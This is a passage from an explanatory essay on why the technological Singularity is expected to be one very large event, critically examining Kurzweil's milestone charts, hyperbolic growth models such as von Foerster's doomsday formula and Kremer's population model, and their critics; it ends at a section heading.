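# Why the Singularity Is Expected to Be a Single, Very Large Event

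## What the Singularity is said to be, and what "large" means

The technological Singularity is a supposed break in history that technology would cause, usually by producing minds more capable than human ones. Writers who expect it compare it with the appearance of the human species, or at least with the Industrial Revolution. They rarely compare it with the telephone or the jet engine, though both changed how people live. They also call it "the" Singularity, which suggests that they expect only one. Earlier technologies arrived as one invention among many, and the reasons for expecting a single event of this size depend on what people claim when they use the word. Those claims have varied over the years.

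### The history of the word

The usage goes back to an obituary of John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing and game theory, by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Later writers often print this as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary of a talk between the two friends, included in passing. Ulam mentions no thinking machine and no mechanism, and his only indication of the singularity's size is that ordinary life would not go on as before.

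Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave "Singularity" its present sense, first in a 1983 magazine article and then in a paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected "change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth" from a single cause, the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind, but he thought normal progress would not produce so large a change. Without superhuman minds, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". By that standard, if human minds alone invented fusion power, cheap spaceflight and a cure for cancer, that would not be a Singularity.

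The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide public with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, describes a future period of change so fast and so deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil estimated that the whole twentieth century achieved about twenty years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and that the twenty-first will achieve about 20,000, a thousand times as much. He assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the pace it reaches by its end, ten decades add up to 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. (Treating the growth as continuous gives about 15,000, which is the same order of magnitude.) Nobody can measure "years of progress" directly, so the thousandfold figure is only as reliable as the assumed doubling.

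Kurzweil's book calls the Singularity a period. A year later, in *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006), he called it the "most profound and transformative event in the history of humanity". He used "period" and "event" interchangeably, and so have most people since.

### Three schools and a common form

By 2007, the word "Singularity" had several meanings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence (AI) theorist, sorted its users into three schools on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the research group he founded. In his account, each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder version of it.

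Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technology helps produce more technology, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its bold version adds that progress follows smooth curves, which would let forecasters date future inventions with fair precision. Vinge belongs to the event horizon school, named after the boundary around a black hole that light cannot escape. Its members reason that because human brains have produced all progress so far, the future will become different in kind once technology improves on those brains. The bold version is that nobody can predict such a future at all, because predicting a smarter mind requires being equally smart. For example, you would have to play chess as well as a chess computer to know where it will move. Yudkowsky placed himself in the intelligence explosion school,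 together with the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off a runaway process of improvement. In the bold version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process accelerates until it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another but the bold ones conflict. For example, suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware capacity, to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. This assumes that the future of those machines is predictable, which contradicts the event horizon school, and that the machines do not speed up the trend, which contradicts the explosion school. Readers should therefore be suspicious when smooth curves, an unknowable future and runaway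 growth in intelligence are presented as three proofs of one event, because in their bold forms, evidence for any of them counts against the other two.

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) makes finer distinctions, listing nine meanings of the term. In one of them, the Singularity is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, when technological change stops speeding up and begins to slow. That is nearly the opposite of what most people have in mind. Sandberg adds that writers also disagree about whether the Singularity is local or worldwide, whether it takes hours or centuries, and whether what matters is the moment itself or the long trend leading to it.

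Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, identified two features that accounts of the Singularity share, acceleration and discontinuity. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, built on these in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He defines a singularity hypothesis as one that names a quantity, such as calculations per dollar, economic output or the intelligence of machines, and claims that its growth will accelerate and that the accelerated growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Eden (2016) added superintelligence, meaning minds far beyond the best human ones in nearly all intellectual work, as a third feature of every careful account.

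The form is useful because it shows that growth in a quantity, however fast, does not by itself imply a discontinuity in history. Calculations per dollar grew exponentially throughout the 1970s and 1980s, but historians don't rank those decades with the invention of farming. Anyone who fills in the form needs to explain why growth in the chosen quantity, past some level, should change everything else.

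### Five claims in one word

People who use the word "discontinuity" may mean that the change is very large, that it is fast, that nobody can foresee its outcome, that nobody can undo it, that it happens only once, or some combination of these. Kurzweil's one-sentence definition includes size, speed and irreversibility.

People most often confuse size with speed, and Thorstad gives figures that show the difference. Suppose machine intelligence grows a thousandfold. That takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, twenty years if it doubles every two years, and just under eighteen months in a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The growth is the same size in each case, but a society with 350 years to adjust would experience it very differently from one with eighteen months.

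Past changes also show that the other claims are separable. A chart in Kurzweil's chapter places spoken language, agriculture, printing and electricity in a single series of milestones, but they look much less alike when compared on each of the five claims separately.

The printing press had large effects on religion, science and schooling that no printer in Mainz in 1450 could have foreseen. But it spread slowly. According to a speaker in a talk archived by the Computer History Museum (2013), the press took two centuries to spread, while the telephone took half a century to reach a quarter of the population. The press was also not unique, since printers in China and Korea had used movable type long before Gutenberg. Reversal was at least conceivable, because rulers could license presses or shut them, and some did.

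Electricity also brought a large change, and it spread faster, over decades. The change is now irreversible in practice, because a modern city would stop working within days without current. But engineers of the 1890s could describe much of what was coming, such as electric light, trams and factory motors. Electricity was also one of a series of comparable changes, after steam power and before computers.

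Farming was a much bigger change. Towns, states and writing all depend on it. It also took thousands of years, so most people who lived through it would have noticed little change in their lifetimes. It was irreversible because once a population outgrows what wild food can feed, most of its members would starve if it returned to foraging. Whether it was unique depends on how one counts, because people took up farming independently in the Middle East, China and the Americas.

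Language is the best precedent for what Vinge had in mind. It may have arisen only once, and it was unforeseeable in a stronger sense than printing was, because creatures without language could not have asked what was coming. Researchers disagree widely about when it began and whether it emerged suddenly or gradually.

Nobody calls printing or electricity a Singularity, although the effects of printing were largely unpredictable and those of electricity are irreversible. A case for something extraordinary therefore has to rest on size, speed or uniqueness. Among these four cases, the largest changes, farming and probably language, were also the slowest, whereas the Singularity is supposed to be both enormous and quick. The precedents show that enormous changes can happen, but they don't support the idea that one could happen within a few years. Anyone who believes that needs a separate reason,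 such as a change in the speed of invention itself.

### A scale of magnitude

"Large" can also be defined on a scale of four steps. An ordinary invention, such as the zip fastener, improves only one activity. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions. A change like the Industrial Revolution combines several general-purpose technologies and alters where most people live, what work they do and how fast the economy grows. A change like the rise of humans alters the source of new designs, which in that case shifted from natural selection mostly to brains.

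Vinge's claim clearly belongs on the top step. The view of the writers Alvin and Heidi Toffler belongs slightly lower. Eden and colleagues recount that in 1970 the Tofflers judged the shift to an economy built on knowledge to be probably "bigger, deeper, and more important than the industrial revolution", though they were not thinking of superhuman machines. It is unclear where von Neumann's view belongs. A sceptic who says that AI will be "only" another electricity already accepts that the change will be large, and disagrees only about the top two steps.

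Some writers measure the Singularity by the machine's intelligence instead of its effects. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Thorstad quotes, discusses a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Such a machine would have little effect on history if it only solved puzzles. The claim that it would cause a very large change requires further premises about what it could do in the world and how soon.

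"Large" here also means large relative to human history. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both the acceleration and the coming of superintelligence, but denies that there will be a discontinuity. He sees no reason to rank this step above earlier increases in complexity over the whole history of the cosmos. He may well be right about the cosmos, but people who ask whether the Singularity would be large usually want to know how it compares with the changes humans have been through.

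### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the case for a Singularity rests on growth curves. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, while under hyperbolic growth the doubling time shrinks so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In the table below, three quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years. After that, the linear one adds 1 every ten years, the exponential one doubles every ten years, and the hyperbolic one doubles in half the time of its previous doubling.

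| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 18.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 19.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 200 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

The hyperbolic doublings take 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 years and so on, so any number of them fits within twenty years. The formula is 20/(20 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years elapsed, and at *t* = 20 the denominator is zero. Sandberg gives the general rule for a quantity *X* that grows each year by *g* × *X*^φ, where *g* is a constant. If the exponent φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1, as in the table, where it is 2, *X* reaches infinity in finite time. In exponential growth, each unit adds the same amount however many units there are, while in hyperbolic growth, each unit adds more as the total rises.

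The difference matters to the idea of a single event because an exponential curve has no special point. The values in the exponential column double every ten years, forever. Kurzweil describes a "knee of the curve" where the trend turns explosive, but its position depends on the choice of axes. He grants that growth rates stay finite and that there is no mathematical rupture, but says there is a break for unenhanced humans, who can no longer keep up. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that many proponents argue only for exponential growth. If so, their argument may support very large change over time, but they still need something else to single out one event, perhaps a threshold such as the first machine that outthinks its designers.

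Hyperbolic growth formulas reach infinity at a specific date, the finite-time singularity, but hardly anyone expects output to become infinite. Some economists reject such formulas because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too hasty, since a formula can fit the present and near future well even if it stops applying before the singularity. On this view, the infinity is a sign that some process the model leaves out must take over first.

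World population is the standard example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbolic formula for it that, as Thorstad recounts, reached infinity in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. A different process took over well before then. People had fewer children, growth slowed, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the total would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The formula was a fair indication that the growth pattern would have to change, but it did not show whether the change would be a collapse, a levelling-off or a new and faster kind of growth.

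## The argument from a long and accelerating history to a large ending

Von Foerster's formula covered about two thousand years of population growth. Other writers have drawn curves of the same shape through a far longer past, beginning with the first galaxies or the first living cells, and some of them conclude that an enormous change is close. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. History, including the history of life, is a long series of transformations, and the wait between one and the next keeps getting shorter.
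2. One general cause drives the whole series, and it is still at work.
3. A series that speeds up like this can't continue unchanged, and it won't fade out either.
4. So its last stage will be at least as large as the ones before it.

In short, the argument is that a large history implies a large ending. Its steps come from different people, and some of those who did most to establish the first step reject the last one.

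An "ending" can be a culmination that everything earlier was building up to, an extinction, or just the final stage of a series, after which changes of that kind stop or slow down. A culmination is large by definition, but a final stage needn't be. Antarctica was the last continent that explorers found, and finding it changed far fewer lives than finding the Americas did. Extinction is a total loss for a species, however eventful or uneventful its past. It is easy to show that a series must reach a final stage and then call that stage a culmination without further argument.

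### Kurzweil's epochs and his law

Kurzweil gave the argument its best-known form. In *The Six Epochs* he divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to what carries information. First atoms carry it, then DNA, then brains, then technology. Each epoch uses the methods of the one before it to create the next. The Singularity begins with the fifth epoch, when technology merges with human intelligence. Kurzweil calls the Singularity a "culmination", though a sixth epoch follows, in which intelligence spreads out from Earth through the matter and energy of the universe.

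Kurzweil (2001) had already argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that progress speeds up because the methods evolution produces, whether in organisms or machines, help produce better ones. When a method succeeds, people also invest more in it, which increases the acceleration itself. Each method eventually reaches its limits, and another replaces it. His main example is computing. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Over that period, engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally integrated circuits.

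Kurzweil drew a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" to show the same acceleration over billions of years. The horizontal axis gives the age of each milestone and the vertical axis gives the wait until the next one, both on logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies by ten. The points fall close to a straight line. The waits shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. To answer the suspicion that he had picked convenient events, Kurzweil overlaid fifteen lists by different compilers, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and all of them showed the same slope.

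The law is plausible for computing, where engineers use existing computers to design better ones. It is harder to believe that one cause produced every point on the chart. The lists include the fall of Rome and the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, and the asteroid that caused that extinction was not the result of accumulating better methods. Kurzweil could answer that the asteroid only made room for new mammals, which evolution then produced. But the chart plots only the dates of events, and the asteroid still determined the date of this one.

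### Two lists and one curve

The most careful work on these milestones comes from Big History, a school of historians and scientists who treat the cosmos, life and humanity as a single story. One of them, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, listed milestones from the origin of life through the Cambrian explosion, stone tools, farming and the first cities to the information revolution of 1950 and the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He found that each phase was on average 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Phases that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total. If one phase lasts 267 years, the next lasts 100, then 37, then 14, and any number of later phases will fit into the 160 years after the first. Panov calculated that his own series would reach its limit in the year 2004.

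Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reanalysed Panov's list together with another, by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, which Kurzweil had reprinted in his book. Modis's list has 27 milestones, from the birth of the Milky Way to the internet. Korotayev turned each wait upside down, so that a wait of 100 years became a rate of 0.01 milestones a year, and looked for the curve that best fitted the rates. For Modis's list it was

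rate = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*),

where *t* is the calendar year. In 1829, with 200 years to go, that gives about one milestone a century. In the year 29 it gives one in a thousand years. Panov's list produced almost the same curve, with 1.9 on top and 2027 as the final date, and in both cases the curve accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the rates.

This is hyperbolic growth, with a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential. Korotayev remarks that Kurzweil charts this curve and, a few pages later, graphs 1/*x* to explain the mathematical sense of "singularity", without noticing that the two match.

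Korotayev was skeptical at first and had many complaints about how Panov and Modis chose, described and dated their milestones. He changed his mind because the two men had worked independently and shared no sources. For the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, their lists barely resemble each other, yet the curves are nearly identical. He concluded that a real and very simple regularity governs the growth of complexity on Earth.

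Taken literally, the formula for Modis's list predicts about five milestones between 2000 and the end of 2026, each supposedly on a par with farming or the Industrial Revolution, and thirteen or fourteen more by the day before the curve reaches infinity. Korotayev, who found the best fit to the accelerating series, doesn't believe this. World population followed the same kind of curve, with almost the same final date, until the early 1970s. He thinks the pace of evolution in general has also started to slow, and that the date marks an inflection point, where acceleration gives way to deceleration, rather than a culmination.

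His colleagues are divided. Korotayev and LePoire's *The Singularity in Big History* describes a volume they edited in which some contributors expect a technological singularity, others expect change to level off, and at least one sees no pattern. Korotayev quotes the view of LePoire, a physicist, that only half of the discoveries have been made at an inflection point. That would leave a lot of change still to come, at a falling rate.

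### Whether the acceleration is in history or in the chart

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks the line on Kurzweil's chart would lead to "now" whenever somebody drew it. In his Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he points out that Kurzweil's line stops about thirty years before the present. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended it to the right, it showed the Singularity already happening. Kelly adds that if Benjamin Franklin had lived to draw the chart in 1800, it would have placed the Singularity in 1800. The same goes for exponential curves on ordinary axes. The latest stretch always looks almost vertical, but if you add ten more years, it looks flatter and the new stretch looks almost vertical.

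Suppose somebody picks one landmark from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million, and so on down to ten years. The wait after the first landmark is 900 million years, after the second 90 million, and after the third nine million, so each wait is nine-tenths of the landmark's age. On Kurzweil's axes these points make a straight line. They would do so even if the pace of change had been constant for a billion years, because the line depends only on how the person spaced the landmarks. Somebody who lived a million years ago and chose landmarks in the same way, counting back from their own day, would have drawn the same line, ending in their own present.

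Modis's milestones come close to this pattern, except that the typical fraction is about a half. Here are seven of them, with the dates Korotayev used:

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone | Wait as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life on Earth | 4 billion | 2 billion | 0.50 |
| Cambrian explosion | 430 million | 220 million | 0.51 |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 0.75 |
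| Farming | 11,000 | 6,093 | 0.55 |
| Printing, scientific method | 539 | 314 | 0.58 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 0.56 |
| Transistor, nuclear energy, DNA | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |

The average across the whole list is 0.54. A compiler who remembered one great event for each halving of the distance to the present would get almost the same average.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber looked at 40,000 years of history, or 2⁹ lifetimes of eighty years, and found that the intervals between the most notable events seemed to shrink to zero within a few decades. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he put the point of convergence at about 2040. But he also suggested that this pattern might reflect how people remember history. Both individuals and societies might give equal amounts of memory to ever longer stretches of the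 past, as much to the last decade, say, as to the whole century before it. He thought this could explain why people in every age have announced that the world was about to end.

Modis has the same worry about his own data. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he recalls a woman who told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone in a thousand years would know what Facebook was.

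This gives Korotayev's best evidence a second possible explanation. His two lists contain different events but follow the same curve, either because a law of nature is behind both or because both compilers spaced their choices in the same way. If the compilers did this, the choice of events would hardly matter, which is what Korotayev found. Kurzweil's fifteen lists are open to the same two explanations. The close fit doesn't show which is right, because ages that run from ten billion years down to a few years will correlate highly with any waits between events that are roughly proportional to them.

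Still, Kelly's objection goes too far if he means that the data could never point to any date except the present. An observer in 1800 who had Modis's milestones up to the Industrial Revolution would see that the last two waits were 901 and 314 years. If later waits shrank by the same factor, the series would converge in about 1943. If they shrank at the average rate since the invention of farming, it would converge in about 2060, also well after 1800. But an observer in 1800 would not have had Modis's list. Their own would surely have included Newton's *Principia* (1687) and the American and French revolutions (1776 and 1789), and the waits between those three, 89 years and then 13, converge in 1791.

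Memory also can't explain all of the apparent acceleration. Stone tools survive in enormous numbers, and their makers hardly changed the design for hundreds of thousands of years at a time. Archaeologists know of very few inventions from that period because very few were made. The pace of change really has risen by a very large factor since the Stone Age, but the exact shape of the curve, and any date derived from it, are much less certain.

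Kurzweil's book appeared before Kelly's essay, but it includes material for a reply. Kurzweil dates the Singularity by comparing the computing power of machines with that of human brains, as Kelly himself reports, and not from the chart. That threshold doesn't depend on when the observer lives, so Franklin could not have placed it in 1800. This is a good answer to the charge that the Singularity is always near, but it makes the long history unnecessary. If the event is large because machines will outthink people, it would be just as large if change had proceeded at a steady pace over the previous four billion years.

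### What the milestones measure

Modis supplied much of Kurzweil's data but became one of his sharpest critics. In *The Singularity Myth* (2005), he complained that Kurzweil failed to define his terms precisely, check his data or estimate his uncertainties. In his 2012 chapter, Modis admitted that only twelve of his own fifteen timelines were independent. He had supplied the dates for one himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Two of the fifteen lists in Kurzweil's chart are Modis's own, so those fifteen are not all independent either.

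A deeper problem is that the charts record when milestones happened and say nothing about how large they were, although size is what the conclusion is about. Modis tried to fill the gap with a definition:

importance = change introduced × time until the next milestone.

He then assumed that all his milestones are equally important, so the change a milestone introduces is inversely proportional to the wait after it. The wait was 6,093 years after farming and 45 years after the cluster with the transistor, nuclear energy and DNA. By this formula, the later cluster brought 135 times as much change as farming did. That may be right, but nobody measured the change. The number results from assuming equal importance, so it can't be evidence that transformations are getting larger.

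Modis fitted an exponential curve and a bell curve to the changes he had calculated this way. The bell curve describes the speed of growth when the total follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply and then levels off. The two curves looked almost the same up to 2000 and then separated. The exponential curve put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with a new one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that. The bell curve put them in 2033, 2078 and 2146. Two decades after his first forecast, Modis noted in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the milestones on the exponential schedule had appeared.

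Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, has since added a milestone, the emergence of AI in 2023, which he considers comparable to the internet or the printing press. It came fourteen years later than his exponential curve predicted and ten years earlier than his other curve predicted. His new analysis uses 128 events since the domestication of fire, including 25 from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. He concludes that complexity is now at its peak and expects the next milestone in about 2050 to 2052.

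One milestone since 2000 is far fewer than the five that Korotayev's formula gives for the same period. But Modis's count can't show whether AI will be the large ending, because he assumes from the start that every milestone is equally important. If AI turned out to matter a hundred times more than the printing press, it would still count as one point among fourteen.

### Why a break in the trend need not be a large event

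The step from acceleration to a break has better support. Panov, LePoire and colleagues argue in *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity* that an evolution whose speed approaches infinity cannot go on as before, so its "mode" has to change as it nears that point, which they put no more than a few decades away. If the trend is hyperbolic, this inference is correct, and it is the strongest part of the argument.

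But a change of mode can take many forms, and the same authors ask whether the next one will be a slowdown. They divide the history of the universe into two "arms", and the first is a precedent for this. It is the longest series of transformations known, and it slowed down after the Big Bang. A great deal happened in the first three minutes, and then matter took a very long time to gather into galaxies, stars and planets. Only the second arm, which covers life and civilisation, speeds up, and it began in a small way, with chemistry on at least one planet. Panov and colleagues also warn that a trend towards a singularity doesn't mean that the singularity will happen.

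Some defenders of the argument appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that the simpler of two explanations is more likely. They say acceleration has been the pattern for billions of years, so anyone who expects it to stop is adding an unnecessary complication. This works against people who posit a reversal for no reason, but not for a hyperbolic trend, because Korotayev's formula has no value in 2029 and gives negative rates afterwards. Everybody has to add an assumption at that point, whether they expect a levelling-off, a collapse or a superintelligence, and levelling-off is among the most familiar patterns in nature.

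Modis makes that last point the centre of his case. Natural growth, he says, always follows an S-curve in the end, as with rabbits in a fenced field, whose numbers multiply and then settle at what the grass can support. Early on, an S-curve and an exponential curve look the same, and most people would notice the difference only once growth has reached about 13% of its ceiling. Modis infers that a trend that starts to look explosive will grow by a further factor of about seven, and at most fourteen in the cases he examined, which include oil production in the United States and world population. Kurzweil, by contrast, expected a factor of a thousand in one century.

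Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he expects a new one to begin whenever an old one flattens, as happened with vacuum tubes and transistors. Modis replies that such chains of S-curves form a larger S-curve, which also flattens. Later events offer some support for both views. In 2012 Modis expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to reach a ceiling of 33% within ten years and then pause before a new wave. Well over half of the world's people are now online. S-curves do have ceilings, but it is very hard to locate the ceiling from the early part of the curve, especially when people keep finding ways to raise it.

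### Long pasts with quiet ends

The latest stage of a growing series is usually the largest so far, but the argument overlooks that another stage may not follow. Suppose a single yeast cell is put in a drop of sugar water that can feed about a million cells, and the cells divide every two hours. After forty hours and twenty doublings, there are just over a million of them. The last doubling added more cells than the previous nineteen combined, so the latest stage was the largest yet. Then the sugar runs low and the cells stop dividing, without any dramatic event.

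Woolly mammoths came from a lineage several million years old, which had spread across most of the northern continents. The last of them, probably a few hundred animals, lived on Wrangel Island, off the coast of Siberia, and died out about 4,000 years ago. Their extinction ended the lineage but made almost no difference to the rest of the world.

A defender of the argument will say neither case is a fair comparison. The yeast doubled at a steady rate and had no way to find more sugar, and the mammoths were not in the middle of an accelerating series of inventions. People are different because they look for substitutes when something runs out, as the English did when they switched from wood to coal. This reply is reasonable, but it relies entirely on the cause of the growth and no longer uses the length of the past or the size of its transformations as evidence.

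To infer a large future change from large past ones, someone has to explain what made the earlier transformations large and show that the same cause can still operate. Even that would only justify expecting more changes like the earlier ones. We would have reason to expect a bigger one only if the next step itself differed in some way. Vinge argues that it will, because new inventions will come from minds better than human ones. His argument may be right or wrong, but it doesn't depend on any count of milestones.

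The record supports a more modest conclusion. Modis's list has four milestones in the last 250 years, centred on about 1775, 1900, 1950 and 1995. If the list is even roughly fair, most people alive today can expect to see another change on the scale of electricity or the computer, which is far smaller than the rise of humanity but large enough that they would be wrong to assume life in 2080 will be much like life now.

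### The resemblance to the last days

The step from a large history to a large ending is weak, but many people find it natural, perhaps because they already know a similar story. In the Christian tradition, history moves through a series of ages towards a final event that gives meaning to everything before it. Kelly compares the Singularity with the Rapture, when many evangelical Christians believe Jesus will return and lift the faithful directly into heaven. In both stories, people receive repaired bodies and great wisdom, escape death if they live until the day, and expect it to come soon.

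The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, places Kurzweil in a line with the philosopher Hegel and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who both saw history as a long upward struggle towards a final fulfilment. Bess sees the appeal of such a story, because it makes sense of suffering that would otherwise seem pointless. Schmidhuber calls his point of convergence the "Omega point", a term he credits to Teilhard. Kurzweil even hopes to resurrect his dead father. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) he describes how an AI might do this using fifty boxes of letters, bills and other papers, DNA that tiny robots would collect from the grave, and the memories of people who knew him.

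Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* dismisses the Singularity by comparing it to religion. It argues that some of the Singularity's admirers are brilliant, but so are some Catholics and Buddhists, and that doesn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible.

The usual reply is that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. August Kekulé said he found the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth, but chemists accept the ring because of the evidence. Likewise, whether machines will design better machines doesn't depend on the idea's resemblance to the Book of Revelation.

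That reply is correct, but it only helps claims that have evidence of their own. Where a step has little evidence, a good explanation of why people would believe it anyway is a reason to trust it less. The criticism therefore affects some versions of the argument much more than others. It has little force against Korotayev's inflection point, which involves no salvation, damnation or reward. The religious parallel applies mainly to the idea that four billion years of evolution have been leading up to a culmination that people alive today will see, and none of the milestone charts contains evidence for that.

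## What the record of population and economic growth suggests

A milestone chart depends on which events its compiler includes. Population and economic output don't have that weakness, at least in principle, because someone alive at the time could have counted the people and the harvest. Several researchers have looked for acceleration in these quantities and found it. Some of their formulas also reach infinity within the lifetime of people now alive.

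### The doomsday formula

The best known of these is the population formula that reached infinity in 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the observation that crowding usually slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. But people can talk to each other and work together against nature, so perhaps a larger human population grows faster, per head, than a smaller one. The three tested this on 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit was

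*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the calendar year. Since the exponent is almost 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half of the remaining time.

| Year | Years left | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 126.87 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1975 | 51.87 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
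| 1994 | 32.87 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The formula predicted population well for more than thirty years after publication, and its errors were underestimates. Stuart Umpleby titled his 1987 update *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. By 1994, halfway to the formula's doomsday date, the real population was barely ahead of the prediction, and it then fell far behind.

Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This is an advantage over the milestone charts, which Kelly suspected would point to "now" whenever they were drawn. The formula does worse when extended into the past, giving a population of one about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

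The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The title of von Foerster's paper set doomsday for Friday, 13 November 2026. In Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way, which extends to 2032, but its formula had already overestimated the 2020 population by almost nineteen billion people. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

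Cohen adds that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep the average family just above two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected some limit of this kind. Time magazine reported his disbelief in 1960. The average number of births per woman did fall, from about five in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s, and in most countries no one imposed the decline.

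### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's team said that communication helps people multiply but didn't explain how. The economist Michael Kremer did in 1993, using two assumptions.

The first is that everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, and that an idea helps everybody once it spreads. With twice as many people, technology then improves twice as fast. If *A* is the level of technology and *P* the population,

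growth rate of *A* = *g* × *P*,

where *g* is a constant.

The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, who wrote in 1798 that extra food leads to extra people and leaves each person about as poor as before. Population therefore rises in step with technology, so the two have the same growth rate:

growth rate of *P* = *g* × *P*, or d*P*/d*t* = *g* × *P*².

The solution is *P* = 1 / (*g* × (*T* − *t*)), where the starting population determines the date *T*. This is hyperbolic growth, and it is von Foerster's formula with the exponent rounded to 1.

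With *g* set to one divided by 179 billion, the mechanism gives a growth rate of 2.0% a year for the 1968 population of about 3.55 billion, close to the actual rate of 2.1%. But for today's population of over eight billion, it gives more than 4% a year, while the actual rate is about 1%.

Kremer also assembled population estimates going back a million years and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to the population until the middle of the twentieth century. His other evidence was a natural experiment that began when the ice sheets melted and rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from each other. When Europeans reached these places, the regions with more people generally had more advanced technology, with the Old World first and Tasmania last. The theory implies this pattern, but four regions make a small sample, and they differed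 in much besides population. The Industrial Revolution is harder for the theory to explain, because it began in Britain when China and India had many times more people. Kremer can answer that inventions anywhere in the Old World eventually reached the rest of it, so only the total population matters. Even then, the theory explains why an industrial revolution was likely to happen somewhere but explains little about its timing.

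Falling birth rates break Kremer's loop at the second assumption. When people began to have fewer children as they got richer, better technology no longer produced more inventors. If the population levels off, the right-hand side of the first equation is constant, and technology grows exponentially, with no finite-time singularity. If the population shrinks, technology grows more slowly still. Doomsday could therefore fail to arrive even though each person kept having ideas at the same rate. The acceleration would resume only if something other than births turned extra output into extra inventors, and some economists think AI might.

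### Hanson's growth modes

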